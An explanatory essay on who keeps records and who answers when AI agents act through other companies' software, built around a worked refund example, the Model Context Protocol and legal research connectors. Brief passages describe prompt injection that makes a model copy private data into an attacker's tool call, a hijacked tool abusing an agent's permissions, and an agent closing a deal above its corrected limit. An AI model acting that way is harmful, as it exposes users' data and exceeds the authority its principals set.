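# Who holds the record, and who answers, when AI agents use other companies' software

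## The parties to an agent's action and the records each can keep

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, calls other software to carry out a step, reads the outcome and repeats the process. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use this loop to distinguish an agent from a single prompt to a chatbot, and describe organisations rapidly deploying agents for internal work and for dealing with the public. Much of that work takes place in other companies' software, such as client databases, payment services and document archives. An action that used to happen inside one company's product now leaves traces at several companies. If the action is wrong, someone has to find and piece together those traces, and someone, often a different person, has to answer for the result.

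### A refund and the companies behind it

Suppose a company that sells garden pumps gives its staff an AI assistant. An employee types that a client received a broken pump and should be refunded for it. The client had bought two pumps in one order, at 480 euros each. The assistant looks up the client in a database run by one outside company, then issues the refund through a payment service run by another.

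The employee is the *user*. The pump company is the *customer*, the organisation that puts the agent to work, usually under separate contracts with the other companies. The buyer of the pumps is a separate party, the client. The *orchestrator* is the assistant together with the company that runs it. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) defines an orchestrator as an AI system that interprets what the user wants, coordinates outside capabilities and controls which of them get the work. The *model provider* supplies the language model. The two outside companies are *vendors*, whose software the orchestrator calls as tools.

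Behind the screen, the orchestrator sends the employee's sentence to the model with a description of the available tools, often in the format of the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to outside software. The model returns text that names an operation ("find client") and its arguments. The orchestrator turns this text into a *tool call*, a single request to an outside service, and sends the vendor's reply back to the model. The model's next output names a refund, a payment number and an amount of 960 euros, the price of both pumps. The orchestrator pauses and shows the employee the prompt "Refund this order?" The employee clicks yes. The payment service moves the money and returns a confirmation number, and the assistant displays a sentence reporting success.

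Both vendors accept the calls because each call carries an *access token*, a string of characters that a service, or an identity system it trusts, issues after checking who is asking. The software sends the token instead of a password, and the service permits whatever the token covers until it expires or someone revokes it. The usual standard for issuing these tokens is OAuth 2.0, which the "Log in with Google" button also uses. Permission that a person or company gives an agent this way is called *delegated authority*.

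One company can fill several of these roles. A model provider that sells its own assistant is also an orchestrator, and a vendor may run an assistant that calls other vendors. Official vocabularies also divide the roles differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) divides duties among model developers, agent developers, deployers and cloud platforms, where "deployer" usually corresponds to the customer. Singapore's governance framework for agents now separates platform providers from system providers and app developers, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* come closest to the division used for the refund. They give the orchestrator its own audit checklist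 and tell auditors to examine the whole workflow, including connected third-party models and services.

### How ordinary business software handled the same refund

Without the assistant, the employee would have opened the payment service's refund page. The page would have shown the amount, asked for a reason and sent any refund above the pump company's 500-euro limit to a manager. The service's log would have listed the employee by name, next to the manager's decision. One vendor would have supplied the screen, the refund operation and the record of both. Hydari and Muzaffar write that the information system itself handled much of the governance, since its approval steps enforced policy, its permissions encoded authority and its logs preserved evidence.

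Vendors now sell access to the operation without the screen. The industry calls this "headless", which Salesforce's *Beyond the Vibe in Financial Services* explains as decoupling the user interface, the "head", from the data and logic behind it. Whether the 500-euro rule still stops the refund depends on where the vendor built it. A rule built into the payment operation stops the agent's call as well, but if the rule is only in the refund page, the 960 euros are paid without any manager knowing. PwC's *The Gatekeeper is leaving* offers a good test, which is that a control works only if it applies on every interface that can invoke the operation. The same article warns that when software connects through a shared account, the audit record can show a single entry, "SYSTEM", in place of individual users.

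Companies have connected programs to one another through shared service accounts for decades, and PwC describes those accounts as a long-known risk in financial controls. The main change is that the calling program now chooses its own steps. A conventional integration ran a fixed script, which the customer could read afterwards to work out what must have happened. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that an agent given the same input twice may make different calls in a different order. An investigator therefore needs a record of the original run, because repeating the employee's request may not reproduce it.

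### Four points of control

Moving the refund from the payment service's page to the assistant shifts control over four things.

The most visible is the *user interface*, including the approval prompts. Whoever designs the prompt decides what a person knows when they consent. Reid and colleagues locate approval checkpoints in the "harness", the software around the model that converts its output into actions, so the prompt normally belongs to the orchestrator. The orchestrator wrote "Refund this order?", and the payment vendor, whose own page would have displayed the amount of 960 euros, had no part in the wording.

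The *evaluation surface* is the place where someone tests, scores or accepts the agent's output, together with the data that this produces. In an office it can be as simple as a thumbs-down button or an employee's follow-up message that the amount was wrong. The orchestrator collects these reactions, while the payment vendor cannot tell a correct refund from a mistaken one until somebody complains. Hydari and Muzaffar focus mainly on the commercial use of this data. An orchestrator that observes which results users accept, reject or revise can use that knowledge to re-rank vendors or, where the contract allows, replace them. The data also bear on fault, because a company that has seen two hundred users correct a refund amount would struggle to claim that the next such error was unexpected.

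The *tool-call log* lists calls with their arguments and results, and both ends of a call can keep one. The orchestrator-side log can cover the database lookup, the refund and everything in between, while each vendor-side log covers only that vendor's own service. Bengio and colleagues assign responsibility for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations to whoever operates the orchestration layer. (An audit trail is a time-ordered record from which an outsider can reconstruct who asked for what, who approved it, what followed and with what result.) This makes engineering sense because nobody else has the whole sequence, but it also means the operator keeps the evidence about its own conduct.

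*Retention and access* determine whether a log is useful to others. If the orchestrator deletes its entries after thirty days and the pump company's accountant finds the error on day forty, it matters little how detailed they were. The same is true if the customer can read the log on a screen but cannot export it, or can obtain it only by asking. There are legitimate reasons to restrict access, since these logs contain client names and payment details, and Bengio and colleagues cite Google guidance that logs themselves become targets for attackers. They also cite an OpenAI proposal to give users a ledger of the agent's actions, which would provide less access than the full internal log. Some operators are also legally required to record events, under the EU AI Act among other rules.

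### Three senses of accountability

People who say that a company is accountable for an agent may mean that it can show what happened, that it has to explain what happened, or that it has to pay for it. Writers do not always distinguish these meanings. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes showing what happened. It defines accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility, and argues that no agent system can have it without adequate records. Hydari and Muzaffar use an older definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) requires identifiable actors, someone able to question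 them and the possibility of consequences, all based on records. In these accounts, payment is at most one of several consequences.

In the refund example, the three fall to different companies. Suppose the pump company's auditor asks why a client with one broken pump got the price of two. The pump company has to explain, because the money and the client are its own. The orchestrator is the one able to show what happened, because it holds the decisive evidence, which is the employee's sentence and the wording of the prompt. Suppose also that the payment vendor had promised by contract to enforce the 500-euro limit on every refund but had built it only into its own page. The vendor then has to cover the loss. Under a different contract, the loss could pass to the orchestrator or stay with the pump company, but the pump company would still have to answer to the auditor and the orchestrator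 would still hold the record.

The three also move between companies in different ways. Companies can shift financial liability through warranties, insurance and indemnity clauses. The duty to explain is harder to transfer. Hydari and Muzaffar observe that a lawyer who files a brief remains responsible for it, however well someone else's software checked the citations. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* reports that Singapore's framework likewise holds organisations accountable for the decisions and actions of the agents they deploy. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) say that regulators want responsibility to rest with the deployer and not the model vendor, yet deployers struggle to keep human oversight over every agent they run. The ability to show what happened moves without any legal transfer,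 to wherever the logging software runs.

Hydari and Muzaffar worry about this last movement. They distinguish formal accountability (who is responsible after the fact) from the accountability boundary (who controls what makes an output defensible). In their example, a firm that sells AI auditing software lets an orchestrator take the client's request, choose which evidence to send, present the conclusion and record the client's acceptance. The firm can still take the blame for a bad conclusion, but it no longer controls the record it would need to defend itself. Their paper is theoretical and its examples are constructed, so it shows that responsibility and control can separate, but not how often they do.

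### Five facts an investigator needs

To find out what went wrong with the refund, an investigator needs the request, the authority behind it, the approval, the call and the effect. The parties differ in how well they can see each of these.

| Fact | In the refund | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The employee's sentence about one broken pump | The orchestrator, and the model provider when it processes the text; neither vendor |
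| Authority | The access token, and the 500-euro limit in force at that moment | The customer sets the limits; the vendor checks the token; the orchestrator holds it |
| Approval | The click, and the words "Refund this order?" | The orchestrator; the vendor only if the call passes the information on |
| Call | A refund operation with a payment number and the amount of 960 euros | The orchestrator and the payment vendor |
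| Effect | 960 euros leave the pump company's account | The payment vendor; the orchestrator has only the vendor's reply |

Someone can find the error in this case only by comparing the employee's request with the agent's call. The payment vendor sees an ordinary refund of a real order and has no reason to think the employee meant to refund only half.

An incomplete log entry can do as much damage as a missing one. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so it proves little more than that something happened. They also show that if a rule depends on a field the record never contains, no amount of other logging can establish whether the agent obeyed the rule. Human approval is the obvious example of such a field. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the log of every exchange between agents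 include the caller's identity, the task description, the authorisation token, the time and the outcome. The list is sensible but omits human approval, so an investigator with only those fields could not tell whether the employee approved the action or was even asked.

An agent's authority is also hard to record, because it can change during a task and because a token doesn't always show who is using it. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent whose owner corrects its limit from 20,000 dollars to 10,000 while it is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, and it closes the deal above the corrected figure. An investigator would need to know both the limit at the moment of purchase and the limit the agent had read. IBM's *The accountability gap in autonomous AI* was written to sell identity software, but it fairly points out that many agents reuse the employee's own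 token. The vendor's log then shows the employee acting in person, and the employee may be blamed for a step they never approved. Bengio and colleagues report that recent research is converging on an alternative, explicit "on-behalf-of" delegation, in which the credentials identify the agent as an agent and name the person it acts for.

An action taken with a valid token can still be illegitimate. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from four other countries, describes a scenario in which an attacker takes over a minor tool in a purchasing agent's workflow and uses the agent's broad permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. Because everything happens under a trusted identity, the logs look normal and the attack is detected late.

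*Digital signatures* help with part of this. Software computes a signature from a message using a secret key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if someone has altered the message. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its outgoing web requests so that the receiving service can verify that they came from the agent and not from an impersonator. Companies can sign log entries as well. According to Reid and colleagues, a signed entry proves that the signer committed itself to the entry's accuracy, but not that the action took place.

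Organisations may be unable to match their records even when each logs its own side honestly and completely. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain, in which nobody can join the records across the boundary between organisations without shared infrastructure. For example, the pump company could obtain one entry from the orchestrator and one from the payment vendor, both for a refund at 14:02, and on a day with forty refunds still have to argue that they refer to the same one.

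## What each side can log when an agent calls a tool

The two entries for a refund at 14:02 would be easier to match if the assistant had sent the payment service more than a bare instruction. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) largely determines what it can send. Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, introduced the protocol in November 2024. Developers now download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the July release announcement of the Model Context Protocol (2026). Claude's directory lists more than 950 outside services, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

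### Host, client and server

MCP divides the software into three parts. The *host* is the application the employee uses, which here is the assistant. It manages the conversation with the model, decides which connections to allow and asks the user for consent. Inside the host, a separate *client* handles each connection. (To avoid confusion, the pump company's own client is called "the buyer" from here on.) The *server* is the program that offers tools, and the payment vendor runs one that handles calls to its refund operation. The orchestrator therefore controls the host and all its clients, and each vendor controls a server.

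Each client connects to exactly one server, so the assistant has one client for the database and another for the payment service. Information passes between the two vendors only through the host. The architecture page of the Model Context Protocol states as a design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host keeps the full history and gives each server only the context it needs. Part of the reason is that vendors can write much simpler servers if the host does the coordinating.

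The principle sets a default, and a host may send more. The vendor decides which arguments its tool accepts, so the payment vendor could add one called "reason" and the model would fill it in. The vendor's log would then contain the model's summary of the request. The summary is useful, but a model that has misread "one broken pump" may well write "buyer returned two pumps" in the same call.

### The refund as the payment vendor receives it

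Before any refund, the assistant's client sends the payment server a request called `tools/list`. The server replies with the name, description and permitted arguments of each tool, and the host passes these to the model. Once the model has named the refund tool and the employee has clicked yes, the client sends the call itself. Under the version of the specification released on 28 July 2026, it could look like this, with invented values:

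```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer (access token)
Mcp-Name: create_refund
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 17,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "payment_id": "pay_7H2K",
      "amount": "960.00",
      "currency": "EUR"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent":
        "00-8f3c1a9e5d7b42c6a0e4f19b6d2c7385-3e9a7c51b2d8f046-01",
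      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
        { "name": "office-assistant", "version": "3.2" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":
        { "elicitation": {} },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    }
  }
}
```

The lines above the first brace are web headers. The rest is a message in JSON-RPC, a general format in which a request contains a method name, parameters and a number for matching the reply to the request. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines most of the fields.

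| Field | What the payment vendor learns |
|---|---|
| `Authorization` | The access token, and through it the account and permissions behind the call |
| `Mcp-Name`, `Mcp-Method` | The tool and the kind of request, repeated from the body so that network equipment can route the call without reading it |
| `id` | A number that matches the reply to the request |
| `name`, `arguments` | The refund tool, the payment number and the amount of 960 euros |
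| `traceparent` | An optional number that log entries for the same task can share |
| `clientInfo` | The name and version of the calling software, optional and unverified |
| `clientCapabilities` | The optional functions the assistant supports, here the ability to put a vendor's question to the user |
| `protocolVersion` | The version of MCP in use |

A sender can reuse an `id` once the earlier request has received a reply, so an investigator can't rely on the `id` alone to identify a request. The assistant may send a different refund with the number 17 a minute later. The sender also fills in the `clientInfo` field, which the protocol does not verify, and the specification advises against using it for security decisions. The field identifies an application but does not show which employee, if any, was using it.

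The request also has no field for human approval. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications show users the arguments before sending them. These are "SHOULD" clauses, which in technical standards are strong advice, while "MUST" marks a requirement. The prompt "Refund this order?" did not follow the advice because it left out the amount. The payment vendor's log would be the same if the prompt had shown 960 euros, or if no prompt had appeared.

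After moving the money, the server replies with the same `id` and a result. The result might contain the text "Refund completed" and a structured version with the amount and a confirmation number. The vendor does not see what the assistant then tells the employee.

### What stays with the host

| Part of the refund | What the host can log | What the payment server receives |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words | The employee's sentence about one broken pump | Nothing, unless the model puts a summary in an argument |
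| Other tools called | The database lookup and the order it returned | Nothing, because the lookup went to another server |
| Rejected plans | Calls the model considered and dropped, or the employee refused | Nothing, because the host never sent them |
| Human approval | The wording of the prompt, the click and the time | Nothing in the standard request |
| Display of the answer | The sentence on the screen, and whether it gave the amount | Nothing beyond the result it sent |

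Rejected plans can be the most revealing of these. Suppose the model first proposed a refund of 480 euros, then changed it to 960 after reading the order for two pumps. The first figure would show that the assistant had understood the employee and that the database result led to the error. Someone with only the payment vendor's log would have to guess at the cause.

The table shows what the host can record, which may be more than its operator keeps. The host has no record of the checks the vendor ran, and it may have no record that a colleague had already refunded the same payment through the vendor's own page.

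MCP gives the vendor no way to obtain the missing half of the record later. A server can request text from the host's model, a user's answer to a question or a list of file locations, but not the host's log. The July release marked the requests for model text and file locations for removal. To get the log, the pump company and the payment vendor have to rely on product settings, contracts or a court. MCP also doesn't specify who bears the loss.

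### What the July 2026 release changed

The maintainers rebuilt the protocol mainly so that large services could spread calls over many machines. Several of the changes also affect what a vendor can log.

Until July, a client opened a *session* with a server, and the server could issue a session identifier that the client repeated on every call. The July release removed both. Vendors lost a possible way to group the calls of one conversation, but it was of little use in practice. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind the change, reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one from launch to exit. The identifier could therefore split one conversation or merge several. The proposal also includes an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source servers, 90 percent of which made no reference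 to the identifier in their own code. That result may not hold for commercial payment services, since few of them publish their code.

Vendors that grouped their logs by session now need another key. Alexander suggests the account behind the token or a separate number for each request. A vendor can also create its own key. For example, the payment server could return a numbered draft refund and require that number in the call that releases the money, so that both log entries include it. This links the vendor's own calls to each other but not to the database lookup. Without sessions, clients can also store a server's list of tools and reuse it across conversations, so a vendor may no longer notice when an assistant had its tools available but didn't use them.

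Clients used to give their name and version once, at the start of a session. They should now send both with every request, which gives the vendor slightly more information, because any single log entry can show which application made the call. The release announcement calls this "client identity", but the sender chooses the name, so it doesn't prove who sent the request.

The removal of MCP's own logging feature will have a limited effect on audit. The feature carries messages from the server to the client, such as a note that the refund service is retrying a failed connection to a bank. It has never told vendors anything about the host, so removing it will reduce what the host can see but not what the vendor can see. The Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling and Logging* argues that established tools already do the job better, such as OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting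 records of what software does. The feature still works, but the maintainers can drop it from the first revision on or after 28 July 2027, according to the register of deprecated features of the Model Context Protocol (2026).

*Sampling*, deprecated at the same time, let a server request text from the host's model. In that request, the server could also ask for context from all connected servers. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* schedules the context option for removal no later than sampling itself. In principle, this reduces what the vendor can see, although few applications ever supported the feature.

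The release also made it easier for a vendor to question the user. The payment server can return a result marked `input_required`, with a question such as "Refund 960 euros for two pumps?", instead of completing the refund. The host displays the question, collects the answer and sends the call again with the answer attached. The vendor's log then holds the question in the vendor's own words and the reply. Earlier versions had a similar feature that needed an open connection while the user decided. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, attributed that feature's absence from major providers' products to poor reliability. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, says in the release announcement that the new form would let its tools confirm a query that would delete data. The reply still travels through the host, so the vendor has to trust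 the host that a person gave it.

### A vendor's panel inside the assistant

The Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* describes MCP Apps, an official extension to the protocol that lets the vendor control part of the user's screen again. The vendor's server links a web page to a tool. When the model calls that tool, the host fetches the page and displays it in a sandboxed frame, which prevents the page from reading the host's content, cookies or storage. The host then passes the tool's arguments and result to the page. If the user presses a button there, the page sends the host a request to call one of the vendor's tools, and the host forwards the call.

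The payment vendor could use such a panel to restore the safeguard it lost with its refund page. The model's tool would only prepare a refund, and the panel would show "960 euros, two pumps" above a confirm button. The vendor can let only the panel call the tool that moves the money. The draft specification *MCP Apps* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025) requires hosts to keep panel-only tools off the model's list.

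This change expands what the vendor can see more than any other July change. The panel receives the call's complete arguments and may receive drafts of them while the model is still writing. If the call is cancelled while the panel is open, whether by the user or by a safety filter, the host must notify the panel. The host can also supply the user's language, time zone and type of device. A vendor that has declared its web domain in advance may be able to collect clicks from the panel without going through the host.

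Salomon and colleagues still let the host restrict the panel's connections further, block its messages or ask the user for another approval. The panel can add text to the conversation but has no command for reading it. Its tool calls pass through the host, so the orchestrator can log those too. In its preview of the release in May, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project presented this as an advantage because actions in the panel go through the same audit and consent steps as any other tool call. Hosts that do not support the extension show plain text, so the panel cannot replace a limit built into the refund operation.

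### How far a trace identifier goes

The July specification also fixed the names of the trace fields. Several developers already used `traceparent`, but a kit that used a different name would break the link between logs, so the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol wrote the name into the specification in a short proposal. In the refund request, the field has four parts, joined by hyphens: a format version, a 32-character number for the whole task, a 16-character number for the caller's current step and a flag showing whether the caller may have kept a record. Two companion fields, `tracestate` and `baggage`, can carry additional data.

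If both companies use the field as intended, the assistant creates the task number when the employee types the request, and stores it with the sentence, the lookup, the prompt and the click. It sends the same number with the refund, and the payment vendor stores it with the 960-euro transaction. When the pump company later obtains both logs, it can search for the number to find which of forty refunds belongs to the request.

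All of this depends on the caller, because the field is optional. Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, tries to add it but makes the tool call even if that fails. When both sides run the official Python kit, the link forms automatically, according to the kit's documentation from the Model Context Protocol, but the records become visible only after the operator configures a place to send them. A careless caller could also use one number for a whole day's work or a new one for every call, and the vendor would have no way to check.

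The larger obstacle is that each company stores its records separately. The May preview described a trace that starts in the host, follows the call into the server and appears as a single tree, which requires bringing both sides' records together. According to a 2025 talk published by AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, the server has to produce records of its work, receive the caller's trace number and export to a shared destination. One company can arrange this for its own systems. But a payment vendor has little reason to send its internal records to every assistant that calls it, and an orchestrator has even less reason to send vendors its users' requests. Each keeps its own records, so the trace number helps only someone who can get both sets.

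One half of the record may also be gone by then. Nwodo and Garg (2026) point out in *Governance as Infrastructure* that operators typically keep only a sample of traces, and only for a short time, and that an entry records timing and structure more than content. They recommend writing a separate, durable record for every request, with the trace number copied onto it. Their minimum record includes the chain of identities from user to agent to tool, the arguments, the rule that allowed or refused the call, and the result. This covers more than the list in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, but neither has a field for the prompt the user saw or the user's answer.

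Many organisations place a gateway, a checkpoint for network traffic, between their agents and outside servers. Nwodo and Garg point out that a call the gateway blocks never reaches the vendor, so the vendor has no record of the attempt. Neither end of the call can fill this gap, so the gateway has to record the refusal with the same trace number. Their paper bases its advice on an invented network of about 50 servers and does not measure how many companies follow such practices.

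The payment vendor gains little from the trace fields. It can group calls that share a task number and quote the number in a complaint, but it cannot tell from the number what the employee asked for. A host could put more into `baggage`, such as a reference to the approval, and the example in the Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* shows a client adding its own session and request numbers to a call. Companies would have to agree on any such field, because the specification does not define one for approval. A matching number also cannot show whether either company edited its entries afterwards. Signed records address that problem.

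### What the maintainers have left to do

The maintainers have acknowledged part of this. Their March 2026 roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) puts audit trails first in a list of problems that enterprises predictably run into with MCP. They called enterprise work the least defined of their four priorities, had no dedicated working group for it yet, and expected most of the results to be optional extensions. They wanted the organisations with these problems to help define the work. That is reasonable for an open standard, but it meant that nobody had yet specified what an audit trail should contain.

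According to the next roadmap of the Model Context Protocol (2026), most of the enterprise effort had gone into authorisation by August. None of the roadmap's five priority areas is about audit trails, although one, on agent identity, would improve what logs can show. The maintainers write that the protocol's authorisation is still designed for a person who approves access in a browser. More and more callers are agents that run in a data centre under their own identity, act for a user who is not present or pass part of their authority to other agents. The roadmap proposes building on existing identity standards so that a server can recognise such an agent and the party it acts for.

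At the pump company, the person who gave consent in the browser may have been an administrator rather than the employee. Anthropic describes an arrangement where an administrator authorises a connector once for the whole organisation. Employees then have access from their first login without approving the connection themselves, and the company can withdraw access centrally. The consent behind the refund token could therefore be an administrator's decision from months earlier, so a valid token doesn't show that the employee ever agreed to let the assistant issue refunds.

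The August roadmap also describes a gap at the other end of the call. A server can return the same result in more than one form, and its developer cannot know which form a given host will show to the model. In the refund, the payment vendor might return the text "Refund completed" and put the 960 euros only in the structured data. If the host gave the model only the text, the model could not have told the employee the amount. The vendor could prove that it had reported 960 euros, and the orchestrator could truthfully reply that its model had never received the figure. The current specification advises vendors to repeat structured data as text, which would prevent this failure. The maintainers plan to replace the ambiguity with a single rule.

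Orchestrators decide what else vendors can see. Anthropic gives developers with connectors in its directory a dashboard that shows adoption, errors, response times and use by product. The payment vendor could use it to spot a sudden rise in failed refunds. But a successful refund of the wrong amount would count as a normal call, because the dashboard measures how the connector performs, not whether the user got what they asked for.

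### The case for keeping the conversation from vendors

There are good reasons not to solve these problems by sending vendors the transcript. The payment vendor needs only a payment number and an amount, but the employee's conversation may also include the buyer's letter of complaint, a remark about a colleague's illness and prices from a competing payment service. When a lawyer uses the research service CoCounsel through Claude, the rest of the conversation may contain a client's confidential account of a dispute. If every connected vendor received the full transcript, it would be stored in several more databases, each with its own staff, retention period and risk of a breach.

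A server may also be hostile, or an attacker may take over an honest one. The Model Context Protocol specification advises hosts to show users a call's arguments, partly because they can leak data. An attacker can hide instructions in a document the model reads, telling it to copy private information into a call to a server the attacker controls. If that server automatically had access to the conversation, the attacker would not need the hidden instructions. The maintainers deprecated sampling for similar reasons, because in their view it exposed hosts to hidden instructions and data theft.

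Alexander notes that identifiers issued by servers, such as a shopping basket number, also end up in chat logs. On a server without a login, anyone who has such an identifier can use it until it expires. Trace numbers also pose a privacy risk, because if the assistant sends the same number to the database company and the payment company, the two could combine their records about the buyer without involving the orchestrator. The proposal that standardised the trace fields covers privacy in two sentences, the second of which advises developers to follow existing data-handling guidance.

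These are strong arguments against sharing the conversation, but much weaker ones against sharing facts about the vendor's own call. The assistant could have sent the payment vendor the wording of the prompt, the time of the click and the answer without disclosing anything the employee had typed. The vendor would have known that the prompt left out the amount and could have refused the refund or asked again, though it would still have had to trust the host's account of the prompt. If the vendor supplies its own question or panel, it at least knows what wording it supplied, but the employee has to answer a second prompt and may click through it as quickly as the first.

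## Legal research delivered through Claude

An assistant can rewrite the text that a legal research service returns before the lawyer reads it, whereas a 960-euro refund from a payment service reaches the buyer unchanged. In May 2026 the two big publishers of American legal research responded to this in different ways. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, opened its legal assistant, CoCounsel Legal, to calls from Anthropic's Claude. LexisNexis, its main competitor, published criteria that would be hard for such a connection to meet. In both cases Claude, or a similar assistant, is the orchestrator, the publisher is the vendor and the law firm is the customer.

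### The CoCounsel connector

Thomson Reuters announced its connector on 12 May, the day Anthropic released more than 20 connectors to legal products, according to LawNext. Thomson Reuters' launch guide, *CoCounsel Legal MCP Connector*, lists four tools.

| Tool | What it does | What Claude gets back |
|---|---|---|
| `start_deep_research` | Starts research on a question, for up to three US jurisdictions | A reference number for the research |
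| `check_deep_research_status` | Checks on progress | The current research plan and the percentage complete |
| `get_deep_research_report` | Fetches the finished report | The report's text, with links to the cited sources in Westlaw and "citation metrics", which the guide does not define |
| `follow_up_deep_research` | Asks a further question about finished research | A second report, once the new research is complete |

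The lawyer asks a question in plain English, and Claude picks the tool and writes the query. A concise report takes several minutes, and an expanded one often takes 20 or more.

CoCounsel is also an agent. In its launch statement, Thomson Reuters (2026) described a new version that is built with Anthropic's kit for building agents, plans its own research and changes its plan partway through. Claude therefore hands the question to a second agent that directs its own work. Claude's side can log the query, the progress reports and the finished text, but only Thomson Reuters can log which cases CoCounsel opened and which it rejected.

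In August Thomson Reuters extended the connector to analysis and drafting. Its current help page, *CoCounsel Legal MCP connector*, still calls the connector a pilot and describes a single tool for all legal work, "Ask CoCounsel". Thomson Reuters says this design is meant to keep legal reasoning in CoCounsel and stop the host from second-guessing it. The change gives the company more control over how CoCounsel does the work, but Claude still words the request and receives the result. Claude and CoCounsel can also work from different facts, because a file that the lawyer attaches with Claude's own paperclip button goes only to Claude.

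Other legal connectors give Claude the sources and let it do the research. The connector from Free Law Project, a nonprofit, gives access to CourtListener, its archive of court opinions and filings. DingDuff, a free connector by two lawyers in Texas, adds statutes and court rules. Its co-founder Kyle Dingman criticises the CoCounsel design in LawNext's *Built by Lawyers, for Lawyers* (2026): "It seems to defeat the purpose of having an MCP server." The choice between these designs determines who holds the research record. If Claude searches the opinions itself, the orchestrator can log every search.

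### What Claude can do to the report

Once the report arrives, Claude can shorten it, combine it with the client's documents or another connector's results, and add material from its training. Lawyers use an assistant for these tasks, but each can introduce an error. A shortened report may omit an exception, a combined one may put a link from one source beside a claim from another, and an added sentence may have no source.

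Two small trials by LawNext reporter Bob Ambrogi show that Claude can draw on other sources even when a legal research service is connected. In May, he asked Claude about the status of a copyright case with the CourtListener connector switched on, and the overview he got drew on both CourtListener and other websites. In July, he asked a legal question with DingDuff connected, and Claude apparently answered without using it. When he told Claude to use DingDuff, the answer changed. Claude had first described a rule as a common-law privilege, but the court had expressly declined in its opinion to decide the common-law point.

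These anecdotes don't establish an error rate, but they are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of its connectors, which Fortune (2026) summarises as a design that lets Claude draw only on live, verified sources. Thomson Reuters itself advises users to name CoCounsel in each request, or to add a standing instruction for Claude to always use it for legal work. That advice would be unnecessary if Claude reliably used CoCounsel unprompted.

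### What the contracts allow

According to the help page, customers may not pass the connector's responses outside the current Claude session in ways that would breach their licence, and the company's general terms prohibit using Thomson Reuters content "with another Professional AI Tool", directly or through an interface such as MCP.

The help page does not define a Professional AI Tool. Claude presumably isn't one, since the company built the connector for it. But the ban could apply to a lawyer who has a second legal research service connected and asks Claude to merge the two sets of results. It could also restrict testing, because running a CoCounsel report through a competitor's citation checker would put the content into another legal AI product.

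Thomson Reuters' *AI Usage Policy* (2026) forbids customers from removing or altering any mark that confirms where an output came from. The policy dates from January and predates the connector. It does not cover cases where an assistant drops such a mark while shortening the text.

Thomson Reuters' US *General Terms and Conditions* (2023) made the customer responsible for combining the company's material with other products, and solely responsible for the accuracy and review of any output. They generally capped either side's liability in a calendar year at about twelve months' fees. Under these terms, a firm that relied on a wrong memo would have had little chance of recovering its loss from Thomson Reuters, although the launch statement had promised "fiduciary-grade AI", which the company defines as its standard for accuracy, accountability and trust. According to Thomson Reuters' *Customer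 Contracting Hub*, the company updated the US terms in September 2026, so the current wording may differ. Its French *General Terms and Conditions* (2025) specifically cover outside services and disclaim responsibility for a customer's use of any that it connects.

### LexisNexis's reasons for holding back

LexisNexis has tested its own connector with language models. Greg Dickason, the company's chief technology officer, describes the tests in *What We Learned from Evaluating MCP-Based Workflows for Authoritative Legal AI* (2026). They compared three set-ups side by side: models alone, models with the connector, and the company's own product, Lexis+ with Protégé.

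Dickason gives two grounds for refusing an integration. One is that the model adds legal interpretations, related statutes or citations that LexisNexis did not supply. The other is that a user could reasonably believe the whole answer was based on LexisNexis material when the model had produced parts of it independently. He also requires that the same legal question, asked several times, not produce meaningfully different answers, and he holds Protégé to the same requirement.

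The rule against additions is much stricter than the rule against misleading users. A memo that put Claude's own suggestions in a separate, clearly marked paragraph would break the first rule without misleading anyone, even if every suggestion were correct. A general assistant could hardly comply without dropping much of the work lawyers want from it.

The three set-ups are a sensible design. Comparing models with and without the connector shows what the publisher's material contributes, and comparing the connector with Protégé shows what changes when the publisher also composes the answer. But the post doesn't name the models or give a sample size or scores. Readers can't tell how often the models added material, or whether Protégé met the consistency requirement.

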